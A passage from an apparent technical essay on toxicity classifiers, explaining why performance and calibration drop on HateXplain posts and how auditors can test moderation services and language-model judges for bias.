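Part of the drop comes from a change in what counts as toxic. Surana counted a post as toxic only if most HateXplain raters had labelled it as hate speech, which was true of 30.9% of the 1,924 posts. A crude insult that raters considered offensive but not hateful therefore counts as benign, although it would probably be toxic by the standards of Civil Comments. If two fifths of the "benign" posts were of this kind, a classifier that perfectly separated both kinds of abuse from harmless posts, but couldn't distinguish hate speech from other insults, would have an AUC of 0.80. The rest of the drop must have other causes, such as differences in slang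 and topics between social media and news sites.

Calibration would suffer even if the classifier extracted all the evidence in the new posts, because the base rate is 30.9% instead of 8%. If the evidence in a given text is equally strong in both datasets, the higher base rate adds 1.64 to the correct log-odds, so a post that scored 0.30 should score 0.69. A developer could estimate this correction from a sample of labelled posts, but it wouldn't improve the ranking.

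The result shows that a fairness measurement from one site may be worthless on another. With an AUC of 0.564, the model barely recognises hate speech in any group, so differences between identities would be weak evidence about bias. Surana didn't test reweighting or group DRO on HateXplain, so we can't tell which objective transfers best.

### Language models and commercial services as moderators

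Many sites now buy moderation as a service or use a general-purpose language model to judge comments, so they never choose a training objective. They can still test for the same failures, but the form of the output limits what they can measure.

The answers in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* are true or false, not scores, so an auditor can calculate a false positive rate and a miss rate for each identity but cannot test calibration.

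Auditors can test more when a service returns scores. *Lost in Moderation* swaps identity terms to isolate their effect on the score. But when one identity gets a higher score than another, an auditor needs real comments with human labels to tell which score is wrong, or whether both are. For a language model, the auditor could use the probability that the model assigns to the answer "true" as the score, and then test calibration and abstention as for a trained classifier.
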